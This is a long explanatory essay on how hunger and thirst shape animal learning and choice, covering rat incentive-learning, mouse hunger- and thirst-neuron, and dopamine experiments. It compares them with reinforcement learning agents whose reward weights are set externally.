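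Lopez and colleagues repeated the test with thirst, using 32 rats in two experiments. Over six days the rats alternated between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half tasted a flavoured sugar or starch solution on their thirsty days, and the other half tasted it on the days they had water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while thirsty. The table gives their presses in the extinction test as a percentage of those in the last training session.

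| State when first tasting the solution | State in the test | Presses, % of last session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40 |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107 |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66 |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53 |

With only eight rats in each group, the numbers are noisy. The 107% is not reliably different from the figures for the thirsty rats, but the 40% is reliably lower than the other three combined. The water had also changed how much the rats valued the solution. When the lever delivered it again, the rats that were not thirsty pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty ones, whatever their earlier experience.

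The rats had missed incentive learning, in which an animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state. A further experiment with 36 rats showed that this learning is specific to the outcome. Each rat learned to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for another, having tasted one solution while thirsty and the other while not. Once the rats had all the water they wanted, they performed less of the action that had produced the solution they had tasted when not thirsty. A general loss of energy doesn't explain this result, because it would have reduced both actions.

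A change from one need to another can have the same limitation. Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to work for sugar solution and for dry pellets, then tested them thirsty. The rats favoured the action that had produced the solution only if they had drunk it while thirsty before. Steven Byrnes, in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an online essay updated in January 2026, recounts that when Shipley and Colwill tried to repeat this in 1996, their rats switched to that action at once. They had used a weaker sugar solution, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they diluted theirs, probably because weak sugar solution tastes much like water, which every laboratory rat has drunk when thirsty. Rats that make the reverse change, learning while thirsty and then going hungry, favour sugar solution over salt water without any special experience.

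The amount of training also matters. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) repeated Balleine's result with food pellets and found that tasting the pellets while full had less effect on rats that had practised longer at the lever, apparently because they had eaten so many pellets while hungry, not because they had pressed the lever more. More experience of the pellets while full restored the effect.

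### Whether training across weights is a fair parallel

Rats and weight-conditioned policies both need experience of a setting before they respond to it properly. A policy trained across the whole range of food weights would pass Balleine's test easily, because it would stop pressing when given a lower weight. The rats that had never eaten the pellets while full look more like a policy trained only with a high food weight, which has had no feedback on what to do with a low one and might well keep pressing.

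The rats and a weight-conditioned policy need different experience, though. The rats only had to learn how much the food is worth to an animal that doesn't need it, and they could learn this without a lever present. In the thirst experiments, they learned it in three half-hour drinking sessions in another room, before they had ever pressed a lever. They later combined this with their knowledge of what the lever did. A weight-conditioned policy has to practise the action itself under various weights, or under weights close enough to generalize from.

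The rats had to discover what a meal was worth, whereas the policy's training program calculates it as w·r, so a food weight of 0.1 has a definite meaning from the first episode. A rat that has just eaten gets a changed signal from its body but no formula for converting that signal into the value of a particular pellet. The closest artificial counterpart would be an agent that had to eat each food in each bodily state to estimate its weight, and then used those estimates to plan. Training on randomly drawn weights resembles incentive learning only in that a wider range of experience produces more flexible behaviour.

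### How close the action is to the food

After pressing the lever, Balleine's rats had to push open a flap to reach the food, and their use of the flap did respond to hunger at once. In the account that Byrnes quotes, rats trained hungry and tested full pressed the lever often but did not go in to collect the food. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but went in frequently.

A weight-conditioned policy would not split its behaviour like this. Cutting the food weight from 0.8 to 0.2 divides the values of pressing the lever and opening the flap both by four. If effort also counts against each action, the agent should stop pressing the lever before it stops opening the flap, because it has more work left to do at the lever before it gets the food.

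*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes a 1995 follow-up that removed the flap. Rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get a pellet. When full, they performed the second action less but the first just as much. Tasting the pellets while full reduced the first action too.

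In the 2005 experiments, the same pattern appeared when the food lost its value through illness instead of satiety. Sixteen thirsty rats performed the sequence for sugar solution in a single session. Half then received an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats sick, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In the next day's test, the rats made sick straight after drinking performed the later action less, but not the earlier one. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the earlier action but not the later one. The lever and chain were on either side of the food opening, and each came first for half the rats, so the smell of the food or the position of the device can't explain the difference. In training, the rats were most likely to perform the later action within two seconds of the earlier one,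 so a very short gap between the actions was enough to produce the difference.

This may also explain a disagreement about illness. Rescorla had found in the early 1990s that a single bout of sickness reduced lever pressing in rats that had not tasted the food again. His cages had no flap, so the rats had one less step between pressing the lever and reaching the food. When Balleine's group removed the flap from their own cages, lever pressing became directly sensitive to changes in hunger.

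The multiplying formula of Zhang and colleagues produces a gradient of this kind, although they designed it for cues rather than actions. κ applies only to the reward that comes next. Suppose the food has a learned value of 1 and satiety sets κ at 0.2. Opening the flap is then worth 0.2. Pressing the lever brings no immediate reward, so with a discount factor of 0.9 it keeps its learned value of 0.9. An animal that followed this formula would press the lever eagerly and then lose interest at the flap.

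### Why the salt lever and the food lever give opposite results

One explanation is that a need can control an animal's behaviour in two ways. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, argued for this from the lever experiments. A need can act through the cues that accompanied the reward in training, which requires no new experience. The salt lever was purely a cue of this kind. A need can also act through the value the animal gives to an action's outcome, which it learns by consuming that outcome in the relevant state. This second route applies to Balleine's lever, which animals pressed to obtain the outcome.

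Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the cue route would require the rat to remember that the lever signalled an intensely salty taste, not merely something bad. Its brain would then have to evaluate that taste according to the body's current state. When a rat plans an action, however, it may rely on its memory of how good the outcome was last time, and these rats had only unpleasant memories of strong salt.

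Byrnes doubts that the difference between cues and actions is the explanation, and proposes timing instead. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt water arrived as it withdrew. A rat that pressed a lever for food then had to walk to the opening and push the flap. In his theory, the brain makes short-range predictions of bodily events, such as tasting salt, and innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem evaluate these predictions according to the body's current needs. A separate, longer-range prediction of how well things will turn out guides actions that are further from the reward, but it is based only on past experience.

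Byrnes illustrates this with a story that Anthony Dickinson tells about himself. In Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon, feeling no nausea until he was close to the stall. In the 2026 update, Byrnes concedes that the theory was too simple. Once Dickinson had gagged on the fruit, even the distant thought of it would probably have made him nauseous, so some bodily predictions must reach further ahead, at least in humans.

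The experiments on chains of actions favour an explanation based on distance, since both steps were actions and only the one nearer the food changed at once. Cues seem to follow the same rule. Dayan and Berridge cite work by Holland and Rescorla in which a cue for food lost its effect as soon as the food lost its value, while a cue that signalled the first cue was less affected. This doesn't rule out two processes, because the strength of an action right next to the food may depend largely on the sight and sound of what comes next. Drug studies give some support for two separate processes. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues gave animals a drug that blocks dopamine receptors. The drug stopped a reward cue from increasing approach and lever pressing, whereas incentive learning did not depend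 on dopamine in the same way. The appetite for salt itself may not depend on the same chemistry as the attraction of a salt cue. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, had no effect on this appetite.

Salt might also be a special case for which evolution provided a dedicated circuit, since a shortage can kill, but an experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas in 1983 counts against this as the full explanation. In Byrnes's simplified description, rats could get salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door while the water door opened by itself, and for others it was the reverse. The experimenters then induced a salt appetite, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever. Both groups pressed equally often, at a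 rate that depended on how much salt water they had encountered in that cage. The new need made the rats more active where salt had been available, but did not direct them to the action that had produced it. A rat following a policy with a higher sodium weight would have pressed only if the lever had opened the salt door.

### Preferring what one learned when hungry

The experiments so far tested whether a new need changes an old preference, while Aw and colleagues tested whether an animal's need during learning affects the preference it forms. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes their study of eleven fish in a Y-shaped maze. During training, only one arm was open at a time. Each fish found food in one arm when it was hungry and in the other when it was well fed, and took 65 trials on average to learn the task. The experimenters then opened both arms and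 gave every fish 24 free choices. The fish more often chose the arm where they had found food when hungry, whether they were hungry or full at the time of the choice.

The zoologist Alex Kacelnik, Lorena Pompilio and their colleagues found similar preferences in starlings and desert locusts. Starlings sometimes chose an option with a longer wait for food over one with a shorter wait if they had learned about the slower option when they were hungrier. The preference can therefore leave an animal worse off, and it does not require a mammal's brain.

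Separate, unweighted values don't predict this. If both arms deliver the same food, an agent of the kind Millidge and colleagues propose learns the same food value for each. Hunger multiplies both values equally, so the agent has no reason to prefer either arm. A fully trained weight-conditioned policy would also be indifferent, because its weight at the moment of choice applies equally to both arms.

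An agent that stored one number for each arm, namely the drive reduction it had experienced there, would behave like the fish. In the model from *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, a portion of food of size r is worth

mr − r²/2

to an animal whose deficit is m. The simulation used portions of 0.2, with m at 2 for hungry fish and 0.2 for full ones. The same portion is then worth 0.38 in one arm and 0.02 in the other. Storing those two numbers would explain the fish but not the rats with the salt lever, which would have gone on avoiding it. Separate values have the opposite success and failure.

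In the paper's explanation, benefit and cost are still separate quantities, but they are hard to learn. A simulated fish has to estimate the benefit r, which is multiplied by need, and the cost r²/2, which is not. If it visits an arm in only one state, it can learn the total but not the benefit and cost separately, because many combinations give the same total. The learning rule settles on a large benefit for the arm the fish visited when hungry, so the fish then chooses that arm in either state. If it experiences several levels of hunger, it can learn both quantities and value the arms correctly. This is a better parallel to training across random weights than incentive learning is, because the agent also needs varied weights to learn what a weight affects and what it doesn't.

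Slow learning could explain the preference more simply. In the most basic version of the model, each meal moves the stored estimate by an amount proportional to m², so an animal with an m of 2 learns a hundred times faster than one with an m of 0.2. The well-fed fish might not have finished learning about their arm. Much longer training would distinguish the two explanations, because a preference caused by slow learning should fade, while one caused by confusing benefit with cost should last until the fish meet each arm in more than one state.

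### What choices leave undecided

An animal may work less after a meal because it values the food less, because it has less energy, or because it learned the task without feeling full and now finds the situation unfamiliar. Experiments with two actions and two rewards, such as the one by Lopez and colleagues, control for differences in energy. Unfamiliarity is harder to rule out when there is only one lever, but it can't explain why the rat ran towards the salt lever, since it would make the rat hesitate.

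It is also difficult to verify that a need is new to the animal. Byrnes suggests that the rats may have been slightly short of salt at some point and eaten slightly salty feed at the time. They could then have generalized from that experience, as rats apparently do from water to weak sugar solution. He doesn't think this is the most likely explanation, but the experiment can't rule it out. The designer of an artificial agent can check the record of every weight the agent trained on.

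Even a clean switch could rely on more than one kind of memory. A rat might store an amount of sodium for each cue and multiply it by its present need, or it might recall the taste of salt and evaluate it afresh. Either method would send it to the salt lever on the first trial. But the first requires the rat to keep a running estimate of sodium during training, when it has no use for sodium and the salt is only unpleasant. If rats use this method, the estimate should be detectable in the brain before any shortage begins.

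## Experiments on the brain: hunger and thirst signals recorded and switched on

Optogenetics lets an experimenter switch on an animal's hunger or thirst signal without depriving it of food or water. The experimenter gives a chosen type of neuron a light-sensitive protein, and light from a fibre in the brain makes those neurons fire. Chemogenetics does the same with a drug that acts only on neurons carrying a matching receptor. Either method makes hunger or thirst an external input, which the experimenter sets as a user sets a weight, while the body's stores of energy and water stay the same.

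### Hunger without a deficit

These experiments usually target a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, that produce agouti-related protein (AgRP). The neurons become more active as an animal goes without food, and silencing them stops mice from eating. *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011) reports that activating only 800 of them with flashes of light made well-fed mice eat voraciously within minutes. Activating more neurons, flashing the light faster or stimulating for longer produced a stronger response. The mice ate rather than drank, and they needed no training or earlier experience of the light.

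Raising the food weight affects a policy that trained on similar weights in much the same way as the light affected the mice. The mice may have had equivalent experience, since even a mouse with a full dish gets hungry between meals. The light probably mimicked a signal they had felt before, whereas the rats with the salt lever were experiencing theirs for the first time.

Artificial hunger affects choices nearly as much as real hunger. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, taught mice that one tone meant food at one port and another meant water at a second. After a night without food, eleven mice earned the reward on 68% of food trials and 29% of water trials. After a night without water, the figures were 28% and 70%. In five well-fed mice, a drug that activated the hunger neurons raised success on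 food trials from 22% to 65%.

Hunger neurons also affect behaviour other than eating. *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* (2025) reports that these neurons change how much mice investigate a new object, and cites earlier evidence that they reduce anxiety and increase risk-taking. In a weight-conditioned policy, the food weight changes only the value of food, unless the weights must add up to 1. In that case, a higher food weight leaves less weight for any entry such as safety, so a policy with that entry would also take more risks when "hungry".

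### An unpleasant signal

Need signals are also unpleasant in themselves. According to *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), mice learned to avoid cues that accompanied activity in their hunger or thirst neurons. An animal can learn from such a signal even when it gets nothing to eat or drink, because it learns to avoid whatever precedes the signal.

For thirst, relief from the signal also works as a reward. Allen, DeNardo and colleagues (2017), in *Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive*, stimulated mouse neurons that respond to dehydration. The mice drank and pressed a lever for water. They also pressed a lever just to pause the stimulation. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* (2017) supports the same conclusion for a neighbouring group of thirst neurons.

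A weight has no such effect, because w·r is zero when an agent neither eats nor drinks, whatever the weights are. An agent with a weight-conditioned policy therefore has no reason to avoid a grid square where its water weight goes up. With drive-reduction reward, an agent would learn to avoid a light that raises its drive, and to press a lever to end it. Suppose the light raises drive by 10 and ends five steps later. The agent receives −10 at the start and +10 at the end, which total −4.1 with a discount factor of 0.9.

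Hunger fits this account less well. Mice in the 2015 experiments did not press a lever to turn their hunger neurons off. Chen, Lin and colleagues confirmed this in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), and then found that mice would press a lever to stimulate the neurons for five seconds. Six mice that had spent three nights with this lever and plenty of food pressed it often, even in a later session without food. They stopped soon after the experimenters disconnected the laser. Six others that had no food during those nights hardly pressed it at all. Stimulation therefore became rewarding only through its association with eating.

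Drive reduction can't explain why a well-fed mouse would do this. Its drive starts at or near zero, so by Keramati and Gutkin's equation no sequence of pressing and eating can bring it more than about zero reward. An agent whose reward is need multiplied by intake would press eagerly, because each bite is worth more while the light is on. This is the same incentive that led the forager to make itself thirsty. The avoidance experiments suggest the need itself is aversive, and the lever experiment suggests it also multiplies the reward from food.

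Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while a drug activated the hunger neurons. Average dopamine levels did not rise without food, but the response when food appeared was much larger than usual. Silencing the hunger neurons in hungry mice suppressed this response to food. The researchers conclude that hunger is unpleasant but makes eating far more rewarding.

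The mice's dopamine responses resemble the product of a weight and a learned value. Hunger alone produced little dopamine, and so did food alone. Even with the hunger neurons active, new chocolate-flavoured pellets produced only a modest response the first time, but a much larger one after the mice had eaten them. A weight-conditioned policy reproduces this multiplication, but its designer would have to add a separate penalty for being in need.

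### A signal that runs ahead of the body

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) recorded hunger neurons in awake mice. The neurons' activity fell as soon as a hungry mouse detected food, before it had eaten any. The size of the fall depended on how palatable the food was and how hungry the mouse was. If the activity reflected only an energy deficit, it would have declined gradually as the meal was digested, so it also includes a forecast of the coming meal's effect on that deficit.

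*A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance* (2025) describes one likely source of this fall, a group of neurons that excite the hunger neurons. When a fasted mouse received a food pellet, the group's activity dropped within seconds, then gradually recovered. Hunger neurons are known to stay quiet for at least tens of minutes, so something else must keep them quiet during the meal.

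The early fall was puzzling because the neurons that make a mouse eat are mostly silent while it eats. In 2016, Chen and colleagues partly explained this by using light to stimulate hunger neurons in well-fed mice, then turning the light off before providing food. One minute of stimulation raised later food intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect levelled off after about 30 minutes of stimulation, and mice stimulated for an hour ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. A half-hour wait between the light and the food reduced the effect only modestly. Stimulated mice also worked for food, pressing the lever that delivered it 223 times on average, compared with 28 times for a lever that did nothing.

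The hunger neurons probably did not keep firing after the light went off. Chen and colleagues cite recordings in which 31 of 33 neurons returned to their earlier rate immediately, and the other two did so within two minutes. The lasting effect must therefore lie elsewhere in the brain. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (2019) attributes it to neuropeptide Y, a chemical that hunger neurons release.

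Thirst did not persist in this way. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons while water was available, mice licked about 508 times, compared with 3 for controls. An hour of stimulation before the water arrived did not change how much they drank.

An external weight neither anticipates a meal nor leaves anything behind when it changes. If a policy's action depends only on the current state and weights, it reverts to its earlier behaviour one step after the user restores the old weights. A designer could add persistence by giving the policy a running average of the weight:

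new average = old average + k × (current weight − old average)

A small k makes the average rise slowly towards a ceiling and decline slowly afterwards. The curve that Chen and colleagues fitted to food intake against stimulation time has the same form. To forecast, the program would also have to predict the coming intake and lower the food weight in advance. It would need both additions, because a forager whose food weight dropped when it saw berries would lose interest on reaching the bush if nothing carried its hunger forward.

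Artificial hunger can also change an animal's food preferences in ways that outlast the hunger. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, mice ate unfamiliar pellets after an hour of stimulation. On later days they ate many more of those pellets than before, even without stimulation. The effect disappeared after the mice spent a night with the pellets in their home cage, and mice that had the pellets at home from the start never showed it. In eight mice, stimulation before access to the less preferred of two flavours of calorie-free gel also reversed their preference.

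These mice resemble the fish that preferred the arm where they had been hungry. Their recovery resembles incentive learning, since eating the pellets when they were not hungry removed the inflated value. A weight-conditioned policy would show neither effect, because a high food weight does not change the network after training.

### Thirst across the brain

Thirst neurons influence activity far outside the hypothalamus. Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, recorded about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice while the mice worked for water until they were sated. In thirsty mice, a cue for water set off activity that spread quickly through the brain. Whether this activity spread depended on a brain-wide pattern that reflected how motivated the mouse was. When the experimenters stimulated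 hypothalamic thirst neurons in sated mice, activity across the brain returned to its state before the mice drank.

A weight vector is likewise a small input that can alter activity throughout a network, so a widespread effect doesn't distinguish a need from a weight, but it does help show where the need acts. If the brain worked out the value of every option first and multiplied by thirst only at the last step, most regions should respond to a water cue the same way whether or not the mouse was thirsty. The recordings fit better with a network that receives the weights early and uses them in all its later processing, though activity from a decision to drink could also spread widely once the brain had made it.

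### Hungry and thirsty at once

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave hungry and thirsty mice hundreds of choices between food and water at equally accessible spouts. An odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it got.

Richman and colleagues found that their 15 mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched. This pattern matched none of the three strategies they had considered, which were to satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, to reduce the stronger need until the two were equal and then alternate, or to choose at random. When hunger and thirst were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. The curve fitted to all the sessions implies an average run of about 16 choices. Mice were more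 likely to choose water when they were thirstier relative to their hunger, but the previous choice predicted the next one better than the needs did.

A weight-conditioned policy would not obviously behave like this. With equal weights and equally good options, a policy that always takes the best action would keep choosing one side or switch at the slightest change in its estimates. A policy that chooses with some randomness would pick each side with equal probability, so its runs would average two choices. If a user lowered the matching weight after each reward, the policy would tend to alternate regularly. Long runs could save travel on the forager's grid, but the mice's heads were fixed in place between the two spouts. Mice that could move freely behaved similarly.

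Thirst had an equally unreliable effect on choice when Richman and colleagues switched it on artificially. During ten seconds of stimulation, hungry mice sometimes switched from food to water and sometimes carried on with food. When they did switch, they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. This need not conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that thirst leaves no lasting effect, since a few seconds of extra drinking would barely show in Chen's totals, and the two research groups stimulated neurons identified by different genetic markers.

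The brain recordings suggest that activity before the odour links need to choice. In the second before the odour, when the mouse could not know that a choice was imminent, about 20% of neurons fired in a way that predicted the choice. Richman and colleagues call this activity a goal state and model it as a ball on an uneven surface. Hunger deepens a hollow for food, and thirst deepens one for water. The ball rolls downhill, but random jolts occasionally knock it from one hollow into the other. The mouse's choice depends on where the ball is when the odour arrives.

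The model implies that a mouse with unchanged needs should be more likely to switch the longer it waits between choices, and the mice behaved this way. Richman and colleagues then stimulated thirst neurons 61 times in two mice with no spouts or odours present. On average, brain activity shifted towards the pattern that preceded water choices and declined slowly afterwards, but some stimulations had no visible effect. In this model, a need biases the animal's goal, but the goal also tends to persist. A designer could build something similar with a recurrent network, which carries activity from one step to the next, but adding a weight input alone would not be enough.

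### A prediction error for each kind of reward

Dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a reward, or a cue for one, is better than expected. On the standard theory, they all transmit a single prediction error, which the brain uses to update a single value for each situation. Millidge and colleagues propose in their Reward Bases model that the brain keeps the kinds of reward apart. Reward is a weighted sum,

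r = Σ mᵢrᵢ

where rᵢ is the amount of reward of kind i and mᵢ is the current need for it. Each kind has its own prediction error,

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(x′) − Vᵢ(x)

where x is the animal's present situation and x′ the next one. The error compares what the animal received, plus what it now expects, with what it expected before. Each value Vᵢ then changes by a small fraction of its own error. The animal applies its needs when it evaluates a situation:

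V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x)

This gives the same total as the standard theory if the needs never change. A change in needs alters the total at once but leaves the stored values the same. Millidge and colleagues suggest setting mᵢ in proportion to the deficit, so that it becomes negative when the body has too much of something.

If the model is right, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than to another. Millidge and colleagues tested this by reanalysing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which Lak and colleagues had made for a different purpose. Five pictures signalled three amounts of juice and two amounts of banana. The monkey's earlier choices showed that it liked the largest portions of juice and banana best, so on the standard theory, neurons that responded strongly to one should have responded strongly to the other. But the correlation between the two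 responses was close to zero and slightly negative. One neuron fired below its resting rate when the monkey saw the picture for the large banana portion, as it would if it compared only the expected amounts of juice.

In 7 of the 19 neurons, the effect of value depended on the type of reward. About one neuron would have passed the same statistical test by chance, and none of 1,000 random shuffles of the reward labels produced seven or more. Most neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards, which rules out the simplest version of the model, in which each neuron responds to only one. Millidge and colleagues show in a simulation that a network can still learn the correct value of each type of reward from mixed signals.

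The monkey wanted both foods throughout, so these data are evidence about the separate errors but not about the weighting by need. For the weighting, Millidge and colleagues used an experiment on rats that had eaten their fill of one of two rewards. Dopamine release in response to that reward's lever was already lower on the first trial, before the rats had earned the reward again. The model reproduces this drop, but its needs were fitted to the data, and a rat that planned ahead and evaluated each outcome afresh would show the same drop.

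To match the rest of the rat data, Millidge and colleagues also had to multiply each prediction error by the current need. This makes hungry animals learn faster, which might explain the fish's preference, but it makes the rats' response to the salt lever harder to explain. If sodium mattered little to the rats during training, they should have learned little about how much of it the lever signalled.

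Mamaligas and colleagues ran a larger test, recording individual dopamine neurons while mice heard both food and water tones in the same session. In hungry mice, 72% of 84 neurons responded to both tones. In thirsty mice, 62% of 69 did. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone tended to respond strongly to the other, and in hungry mice this correlation accounts for 30% of the variation. This counts against separate food and water neurons, at least for cues. It is consistent with the mixed version of Reward Bases, but also with neurons that share one error signal and differ because of noise. Mamaligas and colleagues note that responses to food and water after swallowing involve largely separate groups of dopamine neurons, so the degree of separation may depend on the stage of the meal.

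Need still affected the response to each cue selectively. Activating the hunger neurons in well-fed mice raised the average peak response to the food tone from 2.4 to 6.1 standard units. The response to the water tone went from 1.9 to 1.5, a change that could be due to chance. Since the same dopamine neurons responded to both tones, a general increase in their excitability can't explain the difference. Mamaligas and colleagues suggest that hunger acts on the inputs that carry information about food, or earlier, on the sensory processing of the cue.

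The unchanged response to water is hard to reconcile with weights that must add up to 1, because raising the food weight would have lowered the water weight. Bacharach and colleagues did find such a trade-off when activating hunger neurons reduced the dopamine response to cocaine. Hunger may weaken responses to some rewards without affecting others, which a single rule for rescaling the whole weight vector can't reproduce.

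### Old values and new needs

Millidge and colleagues also consider a network that receives the bodily state alongside the outside situation, which is how a weight-conditioned policy works. They object that it must learn how each need changes each value over a very large number of combinations, and that it might fail the salt-lever test. Reward Bases avoids these problems by assuming the multiplication from the start. It also stores fewer numbers. For a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, it stores 108, while the successor representation, a related method that records how often each square leads to every other, stores 1,296.

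The economy has a cost. Each Vᵢ is the amount of reward i that the animal can expect if it goes on behaving as it did while it learned. Writing π for that policy, the weighted sum is the value of π under the new needs, which may be lower than the value of the best policy for them:

Σ mᵢVᵢ^π(x) ≤ max over all policies π′ of Σ mᵢVᵢ^π′(x)

Suppose the forager is at a fork. The path on the right leads to a puddle with 0.6 units of water. The path on the left leads to a second fork, with one unit of food on one side and a spring with one unit of water on the other. If the forager learned its values while hungry, it always went left and then to the food, so its water value for the left path is 0. When it becomes thirsty, it compares 0 with 0.6 and goes to the puddle, although the best route is left and then to the spring. Random wandering during training doesn't solve the problem, because half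 of the forager's walks to the left would end at the food. The water value of that path would then be 0.5, still less than 0.6.

In the grid simulation that Millidge and colleagues use to illustrate their model, the agent learned its values by moving at random. In a second simulation, the valuable object changed from time to time, and the agent adapted quickly but needed some retraining after each change. Millidge and colleagues attribute the need for retraining to the agent's values being only approximate after limited experience. The fork example shows that the agent could need the same relearning even with exact values.

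A weight-conditioned policy that had trained with high water weights would have found the spring, but such a policy needs much more training. Reward Bases can respond to an entirely new need, but only by choosing among values that reflect its earlier behavior. Animals may combine the two approaches, and an experiment with a fork like this one could show which approach a newly thirsty animal uses at its first choice.

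### Motivation or context in the ventral pallidum

Shuvaev and colleagues compared neurons with a network that has an explicit motivation input. They recorded 149 neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region of the brain's reward system, while three mice heard tones. The tones predicted a large drop of water, a small drop or nothing in some blocks of trials, and a strong puff of air, a weak puff or nothing in others. One large group of neurons was more active for water, another large group was more active for air puffs, and some neurons responded to both.

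Shuvaev and colleagues then trained a recurrent network to predict the outcome of each trial. One input represented the tone, and the other, which they called motivation, was +1 throughout a water trial and −1 throughout an air-puff trial. The network also developed two large groups of units with opposite responses. Units mostly excited others in their own group and inhibited those in the other group, which helps the network maintain its prediction during the delay between the tone and the outcome.

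The second input is better described as a context cue than as a need. In the paper's account of salt, motivation changes the value of the same substance from negative to positive, whereas in the mouse experiment the outcomes themselves changed. A mouse in an air-puff block could be just as thirsty as before, but no water was available. The input of −1 represents which outcomes are possible, and a coloured light above the cage could supply the same information. The mice had no direct input of this kind, so they must have worked out the type of block from the tones and recent outcomes.

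Varying thirst within the water blocks would separate the two interpretations. If the neurons receive a need signal, a drink before the session should weaken their response to a tone for water, even with the same tone, block and drop size. If they receive only the context, the response should stay the same. Mamaligas and colleagues used this kind of design to study dopamine neurons, keeping the tones fixed while changing the animal's need.

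The two groups of neurons don't by themselves show that the brain has a motivation input. Neurons can't fire at a negative rate, so using one group for good outcomes and another for bad ones is a natural way to represent a prediction that may be either. A network trained on the same task without the motivation input might develop the same groups, since it could work out which block it was in from the preceding trials. The pattern of connections is a more specific prediction, which experimenters could test by stimulating one group and recording the other. If the two groups inhibited each other, this would support the explanation of how the pallidum remembers a prediction during the delay, but it wouldn't show whether thirst or context had set the prediction.

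## Experiments on trained agents whose weights are set from outside

Trained agents are easier to test than animals. A researcher can set a weight to any value, look up every weight used in training and, in simple problems, calculate the best possible behaviour. Such tests have found policies that follow their weights closely, policies that do not respond to one of them, and one that does the opposite of what a weight is meant to produce. Even a policy that follows its weights perfectly may only be selecting from behaviours fixed during training.

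### From stored policies to one network

An early method for handling changes of weights kept a list of policies. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to work by Natarajan and Tadepalli in 2005. When the weights changed, the program saved the current policy, found the saved policy that scored highest under the new weights, and continued training from there. Abels and colleagues used a single network instead, adapting the universal value functions that Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2015. Those functions take a goal as an extra input and estimate how useful each state is for reaching it. Abels and colleagues replaced the goal with a weight vector and had the network output a separate value for each kind of reward.

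Abels and colleagues tested the weight-conditioned network in Minecart, a simulation in which a cart digs up two kinds of ore, sells them at a base and burns fuel. The weights are prices, which jumped to new random values every 50,000 steps in one version and drifted towards a new target over ten episodes in another. The researchers measured regret, the gap between an agent's return and the best possible return under the current weights. Over the last 250,000 steps of the drifting version, average regret was 0.07 for the weight-conditioned network and 0.26 for a network that did not receive the weights. It was 0.67 for a list of separate networks, because none had enough time to learn.

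The weight-conditioned network needed continued training on old weights. Abels and colleagues trained it on each stored step twice, once with the current weights and once with randomly chosen earlier weights. Without the earlier weights, its final regret in the version with sudden weight jumps rose from 0.18 to 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.28 of the network with no weight input.

They also tried learning the best possible values for each kind of reward separately and weighting them at the moment of choice. This worked only when one reward far outweighed the others. Each value is correct only if the agent pursues that one reward from then on, so the weighted sum of these values doesn't describe anything the agent could do. The dopamine model of Millidge and colleagues avoids this problem because all its values describe the same past behaviour.

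### A fixed menu

Once the weights are fixed, a problem with linear weights is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one reward. If it has finitely many states and actions, at least one of the best policies always takes the same action in the same state. The number of such policies is finite, though it can be enormous. A grid of 36 squares with four possible moves has 4³⁶ of them, or about 5 × 10²¹. Write v(π) for the vector of returns that policy π earns. The best achievable score is then

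V*(w) = max over π of w·v(π)

With two kinds of reward, the weights are w₁ and 1 − w₁, so each policy's score is a straight line when plotted against w₁. V* is the upper edge of all these lines. Most policies never reach the edge, so no weights would select them. An ideal weight-conditioned policy just selects, from those that do, the best one for the given weights. A coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every weight vector.

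Suppose three policies return (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10) on two objectives weighted w₁ and 1 − w₁. Their scores are 10w₁, 7 and 10(1 − w₁). The (10, 0) policy is best when w₁ is above 0.7, the (0, 10) policy is best when w₁ is below 0.3, and the (7, 7) policy is best in between. An agent that follows the best policy therefore behaves the same way at any w₁ from 0.35 to 0.65, but switches to a different policy when w₁ moves from 0.69 to 0.71.

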